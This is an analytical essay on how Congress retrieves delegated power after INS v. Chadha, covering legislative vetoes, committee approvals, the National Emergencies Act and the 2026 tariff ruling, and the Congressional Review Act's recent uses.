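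White also argued on legal grounds that bicameralism and presentment are meant to prevent the law from changing unless the House, the Senate and the president all agree. Chadha was deportable by law. To change that, the attorney general had to propose a suspension, and both houses had to accept it by staying silent. If any of the three refused, Chadha remained deportable. On this reading, the one-house veto gave the executive and each house the say that the Constitution requires.

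Burger answered that Congress cannot turn executive proposals into law "by mere silence." White admitted that his argument is also weaker for the two-house veto, because under it a decision can take effect even though one house has voted against it.

### The power outlives its condition

When a court strikes down part of a statute, it must decide whether the rest can remain in force, a question lawyers call severability. If the Court struck down only the veto, the attorney general could suspend deportations with no check from either house. If it also struck down the power to suspend deportations, Chadha would lose, since nobody would have had authority to suspend his. Congress argued that the Court could not strike down the veto without also striking down that power.

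The majority struck down only the veto, relying on a clause in the immigration statute that preserved the rest of the law if any provision was held invalid. It also noted that the suspension procedure could work without the veto and that Congress had wanted to get rid of private bills.

Justice William Rehnquist, joined by White, thought this gave the executive a power Congress had never agreed to give. Administrations had asked several times for the final say over suspensions, and Congress had refused each time. The history seems to support Rehnquist, although the text of the clause supported the majority.

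In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), the Supreme Court considered whether a program could survive without its legislative veto. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 required the labor secretary to write rules protecting airline workers who lost their jobs, and it let either house of Congress veto those rules. Airlines argued that the whole program had to go if the veto went. The Court kept the program, applying a test under which a court removes an invalid provision and keeps the rest unless Congress would not have enacted what remains. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) notes that this outcome isn't automatic, but that lower courts have generally kept the delegated power and dropped the veto.

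Congress had granted many of these powers because it could easily block their use. After *Chadha* the powers remained, but Congress could block their use or withdraw them only by passing a law, which the president could veto. House members had refused to accept those terms from Roosevelt in 1938, but the Court's approach to severability applied them to statutes Congress had already passed.

In one important exception, Congress regained a delegated power when it lost the veto attached to it. A 1974 law let presidents delay spending money that Congress had approved, subject to a one-house veto, and by 1983 the House and Senate had rejected 65 such delays. In 1986 the Reagan administration used the power to help meet its deficit targets, and the city of New Haven was among those who sued. A federal appeals court ruled that Congress would not have granted the power without the veto, so both were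 invalid. Congress then passed a new law that allows delays for routine management but not because the president disagrees with the spending.

### Vetoes by other names

Congress also tried to keep control by delegating authority to its own officials or members. A 1985 deficit law required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's auditing office, to determine budget cuts that the president then had to carry out. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. The majority wrote that once Congress has passed a statute, it can control how the executive carries out that statute only by passing another.

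In 1986 Congress transferred control of Washington's two airports to a new regional authority but gave a board of nine members of Congress a veto over the authority's main decisions. The statute described the nine as serving "in their individual capacities," on behalf of airport users. Opponents of an expansion plan sued, and in 1991 the Court struck down the board's veto as an evasion of *Chadha*.

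The drafters had prepared for this by providing that if a court disabled the board, the airport authority could not take any action that required the board's review. When the board lost its veto, the authority therefore couldn't take those actions on its own, and Congress had to design a new check. It gave the board power to recommend changes and delay decisions, but an appeals court rejected that too, and Congress abolished the board in 1996. Few statutes with a legislative veto had such a fallback provision, although it directly addresses Rehnquist's complaint.

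### Report and wait

Most of the lawful replacements for the legislative veto give Congress information or time. The simplest is a duty to report, which places little burden on the executive and doesn't block any action. A "report-and-wait" rule requires the agency to tell Congress what it plans to do and then wait for a set period, such as 45 days, before acting.

The Supreme Court endorsed this arrangement in *Chadha*, and it can work. In 1973, Congress passed a law to stop new rules of evidence for the federal courts before they took effect, and later rewrote them. The delay also gives members a chance to complain, and an agency may change its plans to avoid a fight. But if the agency goes ahead, Congress still needs a new law to stop it.

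Some statutes extend the delay whenever Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, so the agency must keep waiting while the president decides whether to veto the resolution and while Congress tries to override a veto. The Congressional Research Service considers the legality of these extensions unsettled, because a vote of Congress lengthens the wait without the president's consent.

In other statutes Congress simply replaced the veto with a joint resolution. It did this for national emergencies in 1985, and in 1996 it created a fast-track version for agency rules. These resolutions satisfy *Chadha*, but they need the signature of a president who will usually support the decision in question. (EU lawmakers can still block or revoke delegated powers without the executive's consent.)

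Congress made a different choice for reorganization plans. Under a 1984 law, a plan took effect only if both houses approved it by joint resolution. This was constitutional but worse for the president than the old veto, because either house could now block a plan by not acting. The Reagan administration didn't ask Congress to renew the authority when it expired. Congress ended up delegating less, which White had predicted it would have to do to avoid losing control.

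### Why agencies still ask permission

The committee veto has survived in practice, largely because agencies depend on congressional committees for money. In the early 1980s Congress set spending limits on some NASA programs and let the agency exceed them with the permission of the House and Senate Appropriations Committees. When President Reagan signed a spending bill in 1984, he objected to seven such provisions and implied that agencies would notify the committees but not wait for their approval.

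The House committee responded by threatening to repeal both the approval requirement and NASA's permission to exceed the limits. NASA would then have needed a new law for every cost overrun. Its administrator, James Beggs, wrote to the committees proposing that they move the limits out of the statute and into an explanatory report with no legal force. NASA would promise not to exceed them without the committees' approval. Fisher found that NASA was still keeping the promise nine years later.

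The same dispute arose over foreign aid in 1987. Reagan's budget director, James Miller, objected to a rule that officials get written approval from the committees before moving money between accounts. Representative David Obey, who ran the relevant subcommittee, replied, "so the hell with it, spend the money like we appropriated it." Miller backed down. When he tried again the next year, Congress repealed the approval rule along with the authority to move the money. In 1989 the two sides settled on a procedure in which officials notify the committees and wait fifteen days for objections.

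The Pentagon's own manual called for committee approval when defense officials wanted to shift funds between programs. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005) describes how officials wrote to several committees and waited for all of them to reply. If the committees approved different amounts, the Pentagon used the lowest. A federal appeals court ruled in 1984 that the Constitution does not prevent an agency from choosing to defer to a committee in this way.

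These arrangements work because the committee can punish an agency the next year by taking away flexibility the agency values. Presidents leave office after a term or two and can more easily object on constitutional grounds, but agency officials have to face the same committees every year.

Congress has also kept writing vetoes into statutes despite *Chadha*. Fisher counted more than 200 new ones by October 1992, and the 2005 report put the total above 400, most of them requiring a committee's approval. A survey cited by the Congressional Research Service in 2026 found nearly 1,000 between the ruling and the end of 2013. Presidents often sign these laws with a statement that the vetoes have no legal effect. These counts don't measure how often agencies complied with a veto.

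### Did Chadha matter?

Scholars disagree about how much Congress lost. Skeptics say Congress seldom used the veto and has found good substitutes. Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, told a House committee in 1981 that Congress didn't have time to review agencies' regulations. A major energy law of 1975 contained more than a dozen veto provisions, but Congress blocked none of the eleven decisions that presidents submitted under it.

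In other areas, however, Congress did use the veto. It rejected a fifth of all reorganization plans and blocked 65 spending delays, which is not a trivial number. The threat of a veto may also have led agencies to consult Congress before they acted, but this effect is hard to measure because a successful threat made a veto unnecessary.

The effect of *Chadha* probably depends on the kind of power. The decision seems to have changed little in the everyday management of agency budgets, where committees still get their way. It matters more when the president wants to use a power personally and doesn't need a committee's goodwill, as with tariffs or emergency declarations. Informal approval is also a poor substitute for the legislative veto because it gives control to a few committee members, often through letters and manuals that the public never sees. A one-house veto at least required a vote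 of the House or Senate.

Postell argues that the Court should reconsider *Chadha*. Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not give away its legislative power, but courts uphold statutes that let agencies make binding rules under phrases as vague as "the public interest," on the theory that the agencies are only carrying out the law. Postell reasons that if an agency's decision isn't legislative, then a vote to cancel it isn't either, so bicameralism and presentment don't apply. On this reasoning, the Court can't consistently refuse both to enforce real limits on delegation and to allow the legislative veto.

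Postell thinks a 2024 decision, *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, has made this inconsistency harder to ignore. The Court stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it also acknowledged that some statutes give an agency discretion. When an agency uses that discretion, it is openly choosing a policy, and Postell sees no reason why Congress can't take part in the choice. He would prefer strict limits on delegation, but without them, in his view, the veto logically follows.

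Postell is right that Burger's definition of legislative action is too broad, because it also covers agency decisions. But Burger's footnote contains a better reason for treating an agency's decision differently from a legislative veto. An agency must stay within its statute and defend its reasoning in court, whereas a house of Congress can veto a decision for any reason or none.

*Bowsher* is another obstacle to overruling *Chadha*. If a legislative veto isn't lawmaking, it looks a lot like carrying out the law, which Congress may not do under *Bowsher*. Postell replies that both branches may fill in the details of a vague statute. The Court would have to accept that as well, and so would probably have to narrow *Bowsher* to overrule *Chadha*.

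If the Court revived the one-house veto, a party opposed to the president could block a decision with a majority in just one chamber. It now needs two-thirds of both chambers if the president resists, and no party has held that many seats since the 1960s. A revived veto would still be of little use while the president's party controlled both houses.

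## Repeal against a president's veto: the case of emergency powers

Congress can give the president a new power with a simple majority in each house and the president's signature, and presidents seldom refuse to sign bills that make them stronger. The retrieval problem arises when a later Congress wants the power back and the president wants to keep it. If the president vetoes the repeal, Congress needs two-thirds of each house to override the veto. If everyone votes, 146 House members or 34 senators are enough to block the override.

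Emergency powers are probably the clearest example, because the president both declares the emergency and can veto a resolution to end it.

### How far a repeal can go

Suppose the president's power is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and the present grant is 70. The president wants 90. If the members of Congress are ranked from those who want the least presidential power to those who want the most, the median member wants 40. The member two-thirds of the way along, whose vote completes an override, wants 60.

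The president will veto any cut, so a repeal needs the support of the member at 60. She will accept a cut from the present 70 to 50, since both are 10 points from her position, but no lower. Congress can therefore cut only to 50, although half its members want 40 or less.

If that member wants 75 instead, she thinks the president has too little power, so she votes against every cut and the grant stays at 70.

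Suppose instead that the power lapses to 0 unless Congress renews it. The median legislator can offer the president 40, which is far less than he wants but better for him than 0, so he signs. The member at the two-thirds mark no longer matters, because there is no veto to override. The president ends up with 40 instead of 50 or 70, even though no one's preferences have changed.

This assumes that everyone prefers whichever outcome is nearer to their own ideal, and it treats the two houses as one. It also assumes there is no filibuster, the Senate practice that lets 41 senators block most bills. Senators who want less than 20 would rather have 0 than 40, so 41 of them could block the renewal with a filibuster. A filibuster makes little difference to a repeal over a veto, which already needs 67 senators.

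The most important assumption is that the legislature makes the offer. If the president could write the renewal and Congress could only accept or reject it, he would ask for just under 80. That would pass, because the median legislator is as far from 80 as from 0. The president would then end up with more power than the 70 he started with.

### The National Emergencies Act

In the early 1970s, a Senate committee began to study what would happen if Congress ended the national emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 against "communist imperialism." It was the only emergency the committee knew to be in force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025), the committee then discovered three more, including one over a postal strike in 1970.

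The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ended the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. Declaring an emergency gives a president access to powers that Congress has placed in many other statutes. The Act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution and required each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether the emergency should continue. Representative Romano Mazzoli said that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves to come to grips" with the problem.

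A Senate committee reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980, and the Congressional Research Service found no public record of another review until 2005.

The Act contains a limited sunset. An emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, which the president can do alone by publishing a notice. The sunset therefore cannot end an emergency that the president wants to keep. Presidents had made 91 declarations under the Act by February 2026, and more than half were still in effect, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One of those still in effect dates from the Carter administration.

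After *Chadha* made the concurrent resolution useless, Congress replaced it in 1985 with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Senator Charles Mathias, who sponsored the change, thought it made little practical difference because a disagreement between Congress and the president over ending an emergency would lead to the same impasse with either kind of resolution. That was true by 1985, but under the original 1976 law, a simple majority in each house would have been enough to end the emergency.

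### The votes so far

Members of Congress first introduced a joint resolution to end an emergency in 2005. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 by February 2025, and members soon introduced more in the fight over President Trump's tariffs. The table lists the main attempts.

| Date | Emergency | House | Senate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Hurricane Katrina | Sponsor let it drop | No vote | President Bush had already revoked the proclamation |
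| Early 2019 | Southern border | 245–182 | 59–41 | Vetoed; House override failed, 248–181 |
| Late 2019 | Southern border | 236–174 | 54–41 | Vetoed; Senate override failed, 53–36 |
| March 2022 | Covid-19 | No vote | 48–47 | Died in the House |
| November 2022 | Covid-19 | No vote | 62–36 | Died in the House |
| 2023 | Covid-19 | 229–197 | 68–23 | Signed by President Biden |
| 2023 | Five sanctions emergencies | 26 to 30 votes in favor | No vote | Rejected |
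| October 2025 | Tariffs on Brazil | No vote | 52–48 | Stalled |
| October 2025 | Tariffs on Canada | No vote | 50–46 | Stalled |
| October 2025 | Worldwide tariffs | No vote | 51–47 | Stalled |
| February 2026 | Tariffs on Canada | 219–211 | No vote | Stalled |

In fifty years, Congress has ended one emergency by resolution, a month before the date on which Biden had already announced he would end it himself. Both attempts to override a president's veto failed. In March 2019 the House fell 38 votes short. Only 14 Republicans broke with Trump, when Democrats needed roughly 50, Good Morning America reported. The Senate fell seven votes short that October. Biden ended the border emergency on his first day in office in 2021, but the power to declare one stayed in the law, and Trump declared a new border emergency on his first day back in office in 2025.

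Congress does not want to take back every old emergency power. In 2023 the House voted on resolutions to end emergencies that underpin sanctions related to Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria, and more than 380 members opposed each one. Most members seem content to let the president run sanctions policy.

The tariffs were different because simple majorities in both houses voted against some of them. The Senate passed a resolution on the Canadian tariffs in April 2025 and three more that October. *Update on Tariffs* (American Subcontractors Association, 2025) lists the votes, none of which came close to two-thirds. Trump never had to use his veto, though, because his party's leaders kept the issue off the House floor.

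Each house of Congress can avoid voting on whether to end an emergency because it controls its own procedures. The National Emergencies Act gives a committee 15 calendar days to deal with a resolution, after which the whole house is supposed to vote within three. In March 2025 the House voted that the remaining days of its session would not count as calendar days under the Act for resolutions to end certain tariff emergencies.

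Democrats had used a similar tactic in 2021. They switched off the fast-track procedure for a resolution by Representative Paul Gosar to end the Covid-19 emergency, and two days later he introduced an identical resolution. They then switched off the procedure for all resolutions on the subject.

The Republicans' ban expired at the end of January 2026. An attempt to extend it until July failed 217 to 214 because three Republicans joined the Democrats, according to The Daily Signal's *House Votes to Revoke Trump’s Tariff Power* (2026). The next day the House voted to end the Canadian emergency, but the majority was 68 votes short of two-thirds. The resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee, and the bill tracker LegiList (2026) had recorded no further action by August.

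Good Authority (2019), a political science site, argued that even a vetoed resolution can matter, because it may strengthen lawsuits against the president and carries political weight. This is plausible, but a president can also dismiss a resolution. When both houses passed one against the Iran war in June 2026, the White House said it had "no significance," according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026).

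### Learning Resources v. Trump

Nine days after the House vote on Canada, the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug smuggling and the trade deficit, then used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) to put tariffs of 25 percent on most Canadian and Mexican goods and at least 10 percent on imports from all trading partners. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent.

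IEEPA lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat "regulate" imports. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026, six justices held that this power does not include imposing tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts pointed out that a tariff is a tax and that the statute's long list of powers mentions neither tariffs nor duties. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, he wrote, it does so clearly and with limits. No earlier president had used IEEPA to impose tariffs.

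Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to show clear authorization from Congress before it exercises an extraordinary power. The other three justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the sections of the opinion on the doctrine are therefore not binding precedent.

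Gorsuch justified the major questions doctrine by pointing to how hard it is for Congress to take power back. A private person can withdraw an agent's authority when the agent oversteps, he wrote, but once a court reads a doubtful statute as giving the president a power, that power "may prove almost impossible for Congress to retrieve." The government had accepted that if Trump won the case, a future president could use the same power to tax imported gasoline cars to fight climate change. Gorsuch asked what president would willingly give up that power.

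Vikram Amar, a law professor, had published a version of this argument in 1996, when a Democrat was president. He and Mickey Edwards, a former congressman, repeated it in a brief to the Court, where they called presidential power "a one-way ratchet." They wrote that a law needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president who signs it, but a later president may use the law in ways that none of them intended and then veto any attempt to correct the mistake. Amar and Mazzone (2026) quote the brief at length in *The Future of the “Major Questions Doctrine” and Executive Power*.

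I think the strongest case for reading a statute narrowly when its meaning is really in doubt is that a mistake in that direction is easier to undo. If a court reads the statute too narrowly, Congress can grant the missing power by simple majority, and the president will gladly sign the bill. Correcting a reading that is too broad takes two-thirds of both houses to overcome the president's veto.

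### Control through appropriations

Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in dissent, denied that Congress would have needed two-thirds majorities to limit the tariffs. He wrote that Congress "holds the cards" because either house can refuse to approve funding until the president accepts its conditions, and the Senate can hold up his nominees.

In principle, attaching a repeal to a spending bill is a good way to get around a veto. Most government agencies run out of money each year unless Congress votes for more, so their funding, like an expiring power, ends if Congress does nothing. In 1973 President Nixon vetoed a spending bill that would have immediately cut off money for bombing Cambodia. The House failed to override him, but the government still needed the money, and he soon signed a version that ended the funding for the bombing on August 15.

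Kavanaugh cites that 1973 law among his examples of Congress taking back power. His other examples are weaker because they don't show Congress taking a power from a president determined to keep it. President Carter supported the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and President Bush had asked for the Military Commissions Act of 2006. *Constitutional Duels in the Court's Rejection of Trump's Tariffs* (Dreeben, 2026) suggests that the debate should start with how often Congress has retrieved delegated power, and in what ways.

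Withholding money is also a clumsy way to take back one power. If neither side gives in, parts of the government shut down, including parts the president's opponents care about. Amar and Mazzone add that a president can do a lot of damage before the next spending bill is due. Tariffs are especially hard to stop this way because they bring in money and cost relatively little to collect.

Emergency powers can even weaken Congress's control of spending. Trump declared the border emergency in 2019 after Congress refused the money he wanted for a wall. Senator Lamar Alexander, a Republican, objected that no president should use the Act "to spend money that Congress refuses to provide," as Fortune (2019) reported. The Pentagon later took $3.6 billion from military construction projects for border security, according to TheBlaze. After the first attempt to override Trump's veto failed, House Speaker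 Nancy Pelosi promised to end the emergency through spending and defense bills, but it outlasted his term.

### Can courts do the retrieving?

The Court ended tariffs that Congress had been unable to end, which shows that narrow interpretation can work, but the ruling came a year after Trump announced the first tariffs in February 2025. Lower courts had ruled against him but paused their rulings while he appealed, so importers kept paying. Kavanaugh warned that refunding the billions of dollars collected would probably be a "mess."

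The ruling also left Trump with other ways to impose tariffs. Kavanaugh listed five statutes that might authorize many of the same ones, and Trump soon turned to alternatives. One of these laws caps tariffs at 15 percent and 150 days, and others require an investigation first. The power he lost had no such limits, so the ruling was a real gain for Congress, though a smaller one than the headlines suggested.

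Courts can interpret a statute narrowly only where its wording is unclear. IEEPA plainly allows a president to "prohibit" imports during an emergency, and a court cannot ignore that word just because Congress now regrets it. Courts may also misread a statute and take away a power that Congress meant to give. Barrett asked why judges should interfere if the Constitution allows Congress to delegate the power. Congress can always grant the power again, but that is less reassuring in a real emergency, when a divided Congress may take months to agree.

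A narrow reading of a statute is therefore a useful substitute for taking power back mainly against presidents who find new powers in old statutes. Dreeben quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that "only Congress itself can prevent power from slipping through its fingers."

### Bills to make emergencies expire

Several members of Congress want to reverse the default. The version of the ARTICLE ONE Act that the Office of Rep. Chip Roy (2026) published in June would end an emergency unless the president issued an order renewing it and Congress enacted a joint resolution of approval. Senator Mike Lee's 2019 version gave the president 30 days before requiring that approval.

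In October 2025, the Senate voted 50 to 46 to end the emergency used to justify tariffs on Canada, but under present law the emergency continued. If the same senators had been voting on whether to renew it, it would have lapsed, and the president would have had no bill to veto.

Some of them might have voted differently, because it is easier to vote against a president when the vote won't change anything. Members also care about more than the policy itself. In January 2026, House Republicans upheld Trump's vetoes of two minor bills they had previously supported (AP, 2026). Sanctions emergencies would probably win renewal easily, given the lopsided votes of 2023, and Congress might come to approve dozens of them each year without much thought.

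The wording of the renewal would matter too. If the president drafts the order and Congress can only approve or reject it, he is in the same position as the president who asks for 80. Congress would do better if it could approve an emergency but strike out some of the powers that come with it.

A president can also veto the bill, which is the problem it is meant to solve. Congress has a much better chance of getting an expiry date when it first grants a power, because a president who wants the power will usually accept an expiry date to get it.

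## The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a quick way to cancel a federal agency's rule, mainly by removing the filibuster in the Senate. The president can still veto the cancellation, as *Chadha* requires, so Congress can seldom use the Act to cancel a sitting president's own rules. It has mostly helped new presidents cancel their predecessors' last rules.

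Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel one rule in the Act's first twenty years and 22 in 2025. Nine of the 22 were decisions that the agencies had never treated as rules, and some were years old.

### From submission to signature

Before a new rule can take effect, the agency must send it to both houses of Congress and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of a rule is broad enough to cover some guidance documents and policy memos. It excludes rules that apply only to a particular party, most internal agency business and anything the president does personally. Because of that last exclusion, Congress could not use the Act against President Trump's tariffs.

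Members then have 60 days to introduce a resolution of disapproval, counting weekends and holidays but not any break of more than three days for which a house has formally adjourned. The Senate's fast-track procedure has a separate 60-day limit that counts only days when the Senate is in session. Since senators often work short weeks and take long recesses, 60 session days can span many months.

The Act sets the wording of the resolution, which can reject only one rule and must reject it in full. Members who object to a single paragraph must either cancel the whole rule or leave it in place.

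A Senate committee can't block the resolution for long. Once 20 calendar days have passed since the rule was submitted and published, 30 senators can sign a petition that takes the resolution away from the committee. Any senator can then ask for a vote on taking it up. Debate lasts ten hours at most, and a simple majority decides. The House has no such fast track, so the majority party's leaders usually choose whether to hold a vote.

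If the president signs the resolution, the rule loses its force at once and is treated as though it had never taken effect. The agency may not reissue the rule in "substantially the same" form unless a later law specifically allows it. If Congress lets the 60 days pass, it can repeal the rule only by an ordinary bill, which 41 senators can block.

### Why it takes a new president

Presidents normally veto the cancellation of rules that their own appointees wrote, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override the veto. By the time a president who would sign the cancellation takes office, the 60-day period for canceling most of those rules has expired.

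The exceptions are rules from the end of the old president's term. If Congress adjourns for the year before it has had a rule for 60 working days, both counts start again on the 15th working day of the next session. This "lookback" provision is meant to give Congress its full time to review every rule, but its main effect comes after elections.

Suppose an agency issues a rule in October, and in November the president's party loses the White House and both houses of Congress. The outgoing president would veto a resolution disapproving the rule in December. In February, the new Congress gets a new 60-day period to pass one by simple majority, and the new president is willing to sign it. If the old president's party had kept either house, that house could have saved the rule by not voting on the resolution.

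After the 2024 election, the lookback reached rules from August 16 onward, more than five months before Trump took office. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *After Midnight* points out that nobody can know this date in advance, because it depends on when Congress adjourns. An agency that wants its rule to survive has to guess the date and leave a margin.

### The count so far

The first disapproval came in March 2001, when President George W. Bush signed a resolution overturning a rule that the Clinton administration had finished a week after the November 2000 election. The rule required employers to track repetitive stress injuries and change the workplaces that caused them, and business groups had warned of enormous costs. Some observers thought such circumstances were unlikely to recur soon, and the next disapproval came 16 years later.

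The table combines figures from Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025) with a later count by Senator Kevin Cramer in *The Congressional Review Act* (2026).

| President | Disapprovals passed by Congress | Signed | Vetoed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton (from 1996) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| George W. Bush | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Obama | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Trump, first term | 17 | 16 | 1 |
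| Biden | 14 | 3 | 11 |
| Trump, second term to April 2026 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| Total | 60 | 43 | 17 |

The number of canceled rules was still 43 in October 2026. By early December, Congress had also voted to cancel two federal approvals of California's pollution rules for ships and harbor craft, according to gCaptain's *Congress Votes to Roll Back California's Controversial Ship and Harbor Craft Emissions* (2026). If Trump signs both resolutions, the total will reach at least 45.

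Congress overrode none of the 17 vetoes. Only one of the 43 canceled rules was issued during the term of the president who signed the cancellation. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued it in 2017, when an Obama appointee still led the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2021) explains that presidents may be more willing to give up independent agencies' rules because they have less control over what those agencies write.

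The Act may also influence rules that survive, because an agency facing a resolution against its rule might soften the rule to avoid a vote. By late 2021 members had introduced well over 200 resolutions against more than 130 rules, but Congress had canceled only 20 rules, so the threat was probably weak for most of that time.

### The usual route in 2025

More than 1,000 Biden administration rules were open to disapproval when the new Congress met, according to Inside Energy & Environment's *Biden Administration Rulemakings at Risk for Congressional Review Act Cancellation* (2025). Congress canceled 13 of them.

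That figure comes from *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025*, in The Regulatory Review, for which Jones and Revesz examined all 22 of that year's disapprovals. They found that 18 concerned the environment. The 13 rules disapproved by the usual route were mostly minor, and one of them restricted motor vehicles in a single national recreation area.

The Biden administration had protected its most important rules by finishing them early in 2024. Its limits on greenhouse gases from vehicles and power plants were obvious Republican targets, but they were finished before the lookback period began. During that period, the White House office that reviews regulations cleared more than 100 major rules that weren't subject to court-supervised deadlines, and Congress canceled two of them.

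Jones and Revesz credit the office's planning. Richard Revesz ran that office until January 2025, so he is partly judging his own work. Some rules may also have survived only because the Senate ran out of time. Still, Cramer, who argues the other side, also thinks administrations now hurry to finish rules before the lookback period begins.

Courts sometimes decide when an agency must issue a rule. Five of the 13 rules had court-ordered deadlines within the lookback period because campaign groups had sued to force the agencies to act. Congress canceled those rules, and the agencies may not now issue anything substantially the same, so the groups would probably have done better to wait.

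### California's emissions waivers

Federal law generally bars states from setting their own emissions standards for new vehicles, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can grant California a waiver. Under President Biden, the EPA granted three waivers that Republicans wanted to cancel, including one for a plan to end sales of most new gasoline cars by 2035. The agency regarded each waiver as a decision on one state's request, so it didn't submit them to Congress as rules.

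In February 2025 Trump's EPA submitted all three to Congress so that it could cancel them. GAO had found in 2023 that one of them was not a rule, and in March 2025 it said the same reasoning applied to the others. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises senators on procedure, agreed in April.

The House passed the resolutions anyway. On May 21 the Senate decided through a series of procedural votes that the waivers were rules. Senators used an unrelated resolution about hydrogen vehicles to settle some of the procedural questions, according to the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank that tracks the Act's use. The Senate passed the three disapproval resolutions the next day, and Trump signed them in June.

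California sued, but the Act bars judicial review of any "determination, finding, action, or omission" under it. Most courts that have considered this clause think it rules out every claim that someone violated the Act. A few trial courts think it protects only what Congress does, but even that reading covers Congress's decision to call a waiver a rule. Brugger (2026), in *How Republicans supercharged a Clinton rule-busting law*, reported that courts seemed unlikely to reinstate the waivers.

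The Act's limits therefore depend heavily on whether a majority of senators want to respect them. Democrats argued that Republicans had found a way around the filibuster, since a majority could now call almost any executive decision a rule and cancel it with 51 votes. Senator Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs the Senate's environment committee, expected similar cases to be "very, very rare." But on December 3, 2026, the Senate voted 51 to 46 against the EPA's approval of California's rules for ships in port (Incumbent, *H.J. Res. 210*, 2026). Two Republicans opposed the resolution, and no Democrat supported it.

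### Reaching back for old decisions

The other six unusual disapprovals in 2025 canceled land-use plans from the Bureau of Land Management, which decides where companies may mine, drill or graze animals on much of the country's federal land. The bureau had never submitted such plans to Congress. Republicans asked GAO whether the six plans were rules, and this time GAO said they were.

Under Senate practice, the 60 days then start when such an opinion appears in the *Congressional Record*. The oldest of the six plans dated from April 2022. Congress had used the same method once before, in 2018, to cancel a five-year-old action by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

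If an agency never submits a decision, the 60 days never begin, so Congress can in principle cancel decisions dating back to 1996. In April 2026 it canceled a 2023 order that barred new mining for 20 years on about 225,000 acres near Minnesota's Boundary Waters wilderness. GAO had given no opinion on that order. The resolution's sponsor, Representative Pete Stauber, said none was necessary because the Biden administration should have sent the order to Congress.

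An agency can close this gap by submitting everything that might count as a rule, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) recommends. However, GAO found that agencies often don't know when Congress has "received" a rule, because the Act doesn't define the word. GAO has asked Congress to consider fixing this.

### The case for wider use

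Cramer, a Republican from North Dakota, led the effort against his state's plan. He argues that Congress has spent ninety years passing vague laws and leaving agencies to decide what they mean. He thinks it should use the Act whenever an agency goes beyond its instructions, whatever the agency calls the decision.

Cramer's example, the North Dakota plan, is a strong one. The plan closed almost 99 percent of the federal coal acreage it covered to future development, and 44 percent of the acreage for oil, gas and similar minerals. Federal coal there lies in small pockets among private and state coal, and a mining company needs a continuous area to dig, so closing the federal pockets can also prevent mining of the coal around them. State officials expected to lose $34 million a year in oil and gas revenue. A 1976 law requires the Bureau of Land Management to manage its land for "multiple use,"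 and in Cramer's view the plan ignored that requirement.

Supporters also say the Act makes agencies answer to elected officials. Joe Luppino-Esposito of the Pacific Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group that has lobbied since 2017 for wider use of the Act, told Brugger that agencies should be submitting these decisions anyway.

The defenders have a reasonable legal case on the land-use plans. The Act defines a rule broadly, and GAO agreed that the plans fit the definition, as it had for an Alaska plan in 2017. The bureau could have started the 60 days itself by submitting its plans. The case for canceling the waivers is much weaker, because GAO and the parliamentarian had both rejected it.

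But if land-use plans are rules, the bureau should have submitted all of them. Cramer counts 174 approved plans. Larkin (2024), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The Return of the Congressional Review Act*, argues that a rule never submitted to Congress can't be "in effect." On that view, many existing plans may have no legal force, and the oil and gas leases that depend on them could be in doubt. Cramer replies that Congress overturned only the individual plans it voted on. He is probably right about the immediate effect, because several appeals courts have refused to strike down rules over an agency's failure to comply with the Act. Some trial courts disagree, however, so leaseholders still face some risk.

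Even with its wider reach, the Act does little to help Congress against a sitting president. *The new battle for Congress* (Lotz, 2026) describes Trump's veto as the next obstacle for Democrats, who take over both houses in January 2027. But if Democrats win the presidency and both houses in 2028, they could use the Republicans' precedents against anything Trump's agencies failed to submit.

### "Substantially the same"

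The Act bars agencies from reissuing a canceled rule in "substantially the same" form, but it doesn't define that phrase. Depending on what the phrase means, the ban could be the Act's most powerful provision or one of its weaker ones.

On a broad reading, an agency may not try the same general approach again. A disapproval would then take away part of the agency's authority for good, without changing the text of the statute that granted it. On a narrow reading, the disapproval blocks only one decision, and the agency can issue a revised rule. If the broad reading is right, the authority is also harder to restore than to remove, because Congress can cancel a rule with 51 senators, but a law allowing the agency to reissue it usually needs 60 to overcome a filibuster.

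Sometimes Congress cancels a rule that a statute requires an agency to issue. In 2017 Congress canceled a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that made oil, gas and mining companies disclose their payments to governments. The law requiring such a rule remained in force, so in 2020 the commission issued a less demanding version. The Labor Department similarly replaced its canceled rule on drug tests for people claiming unemployment benefits. Cramer notes that Congress canceled neither replacement and infers that the agencies had fixed the worst flaws.

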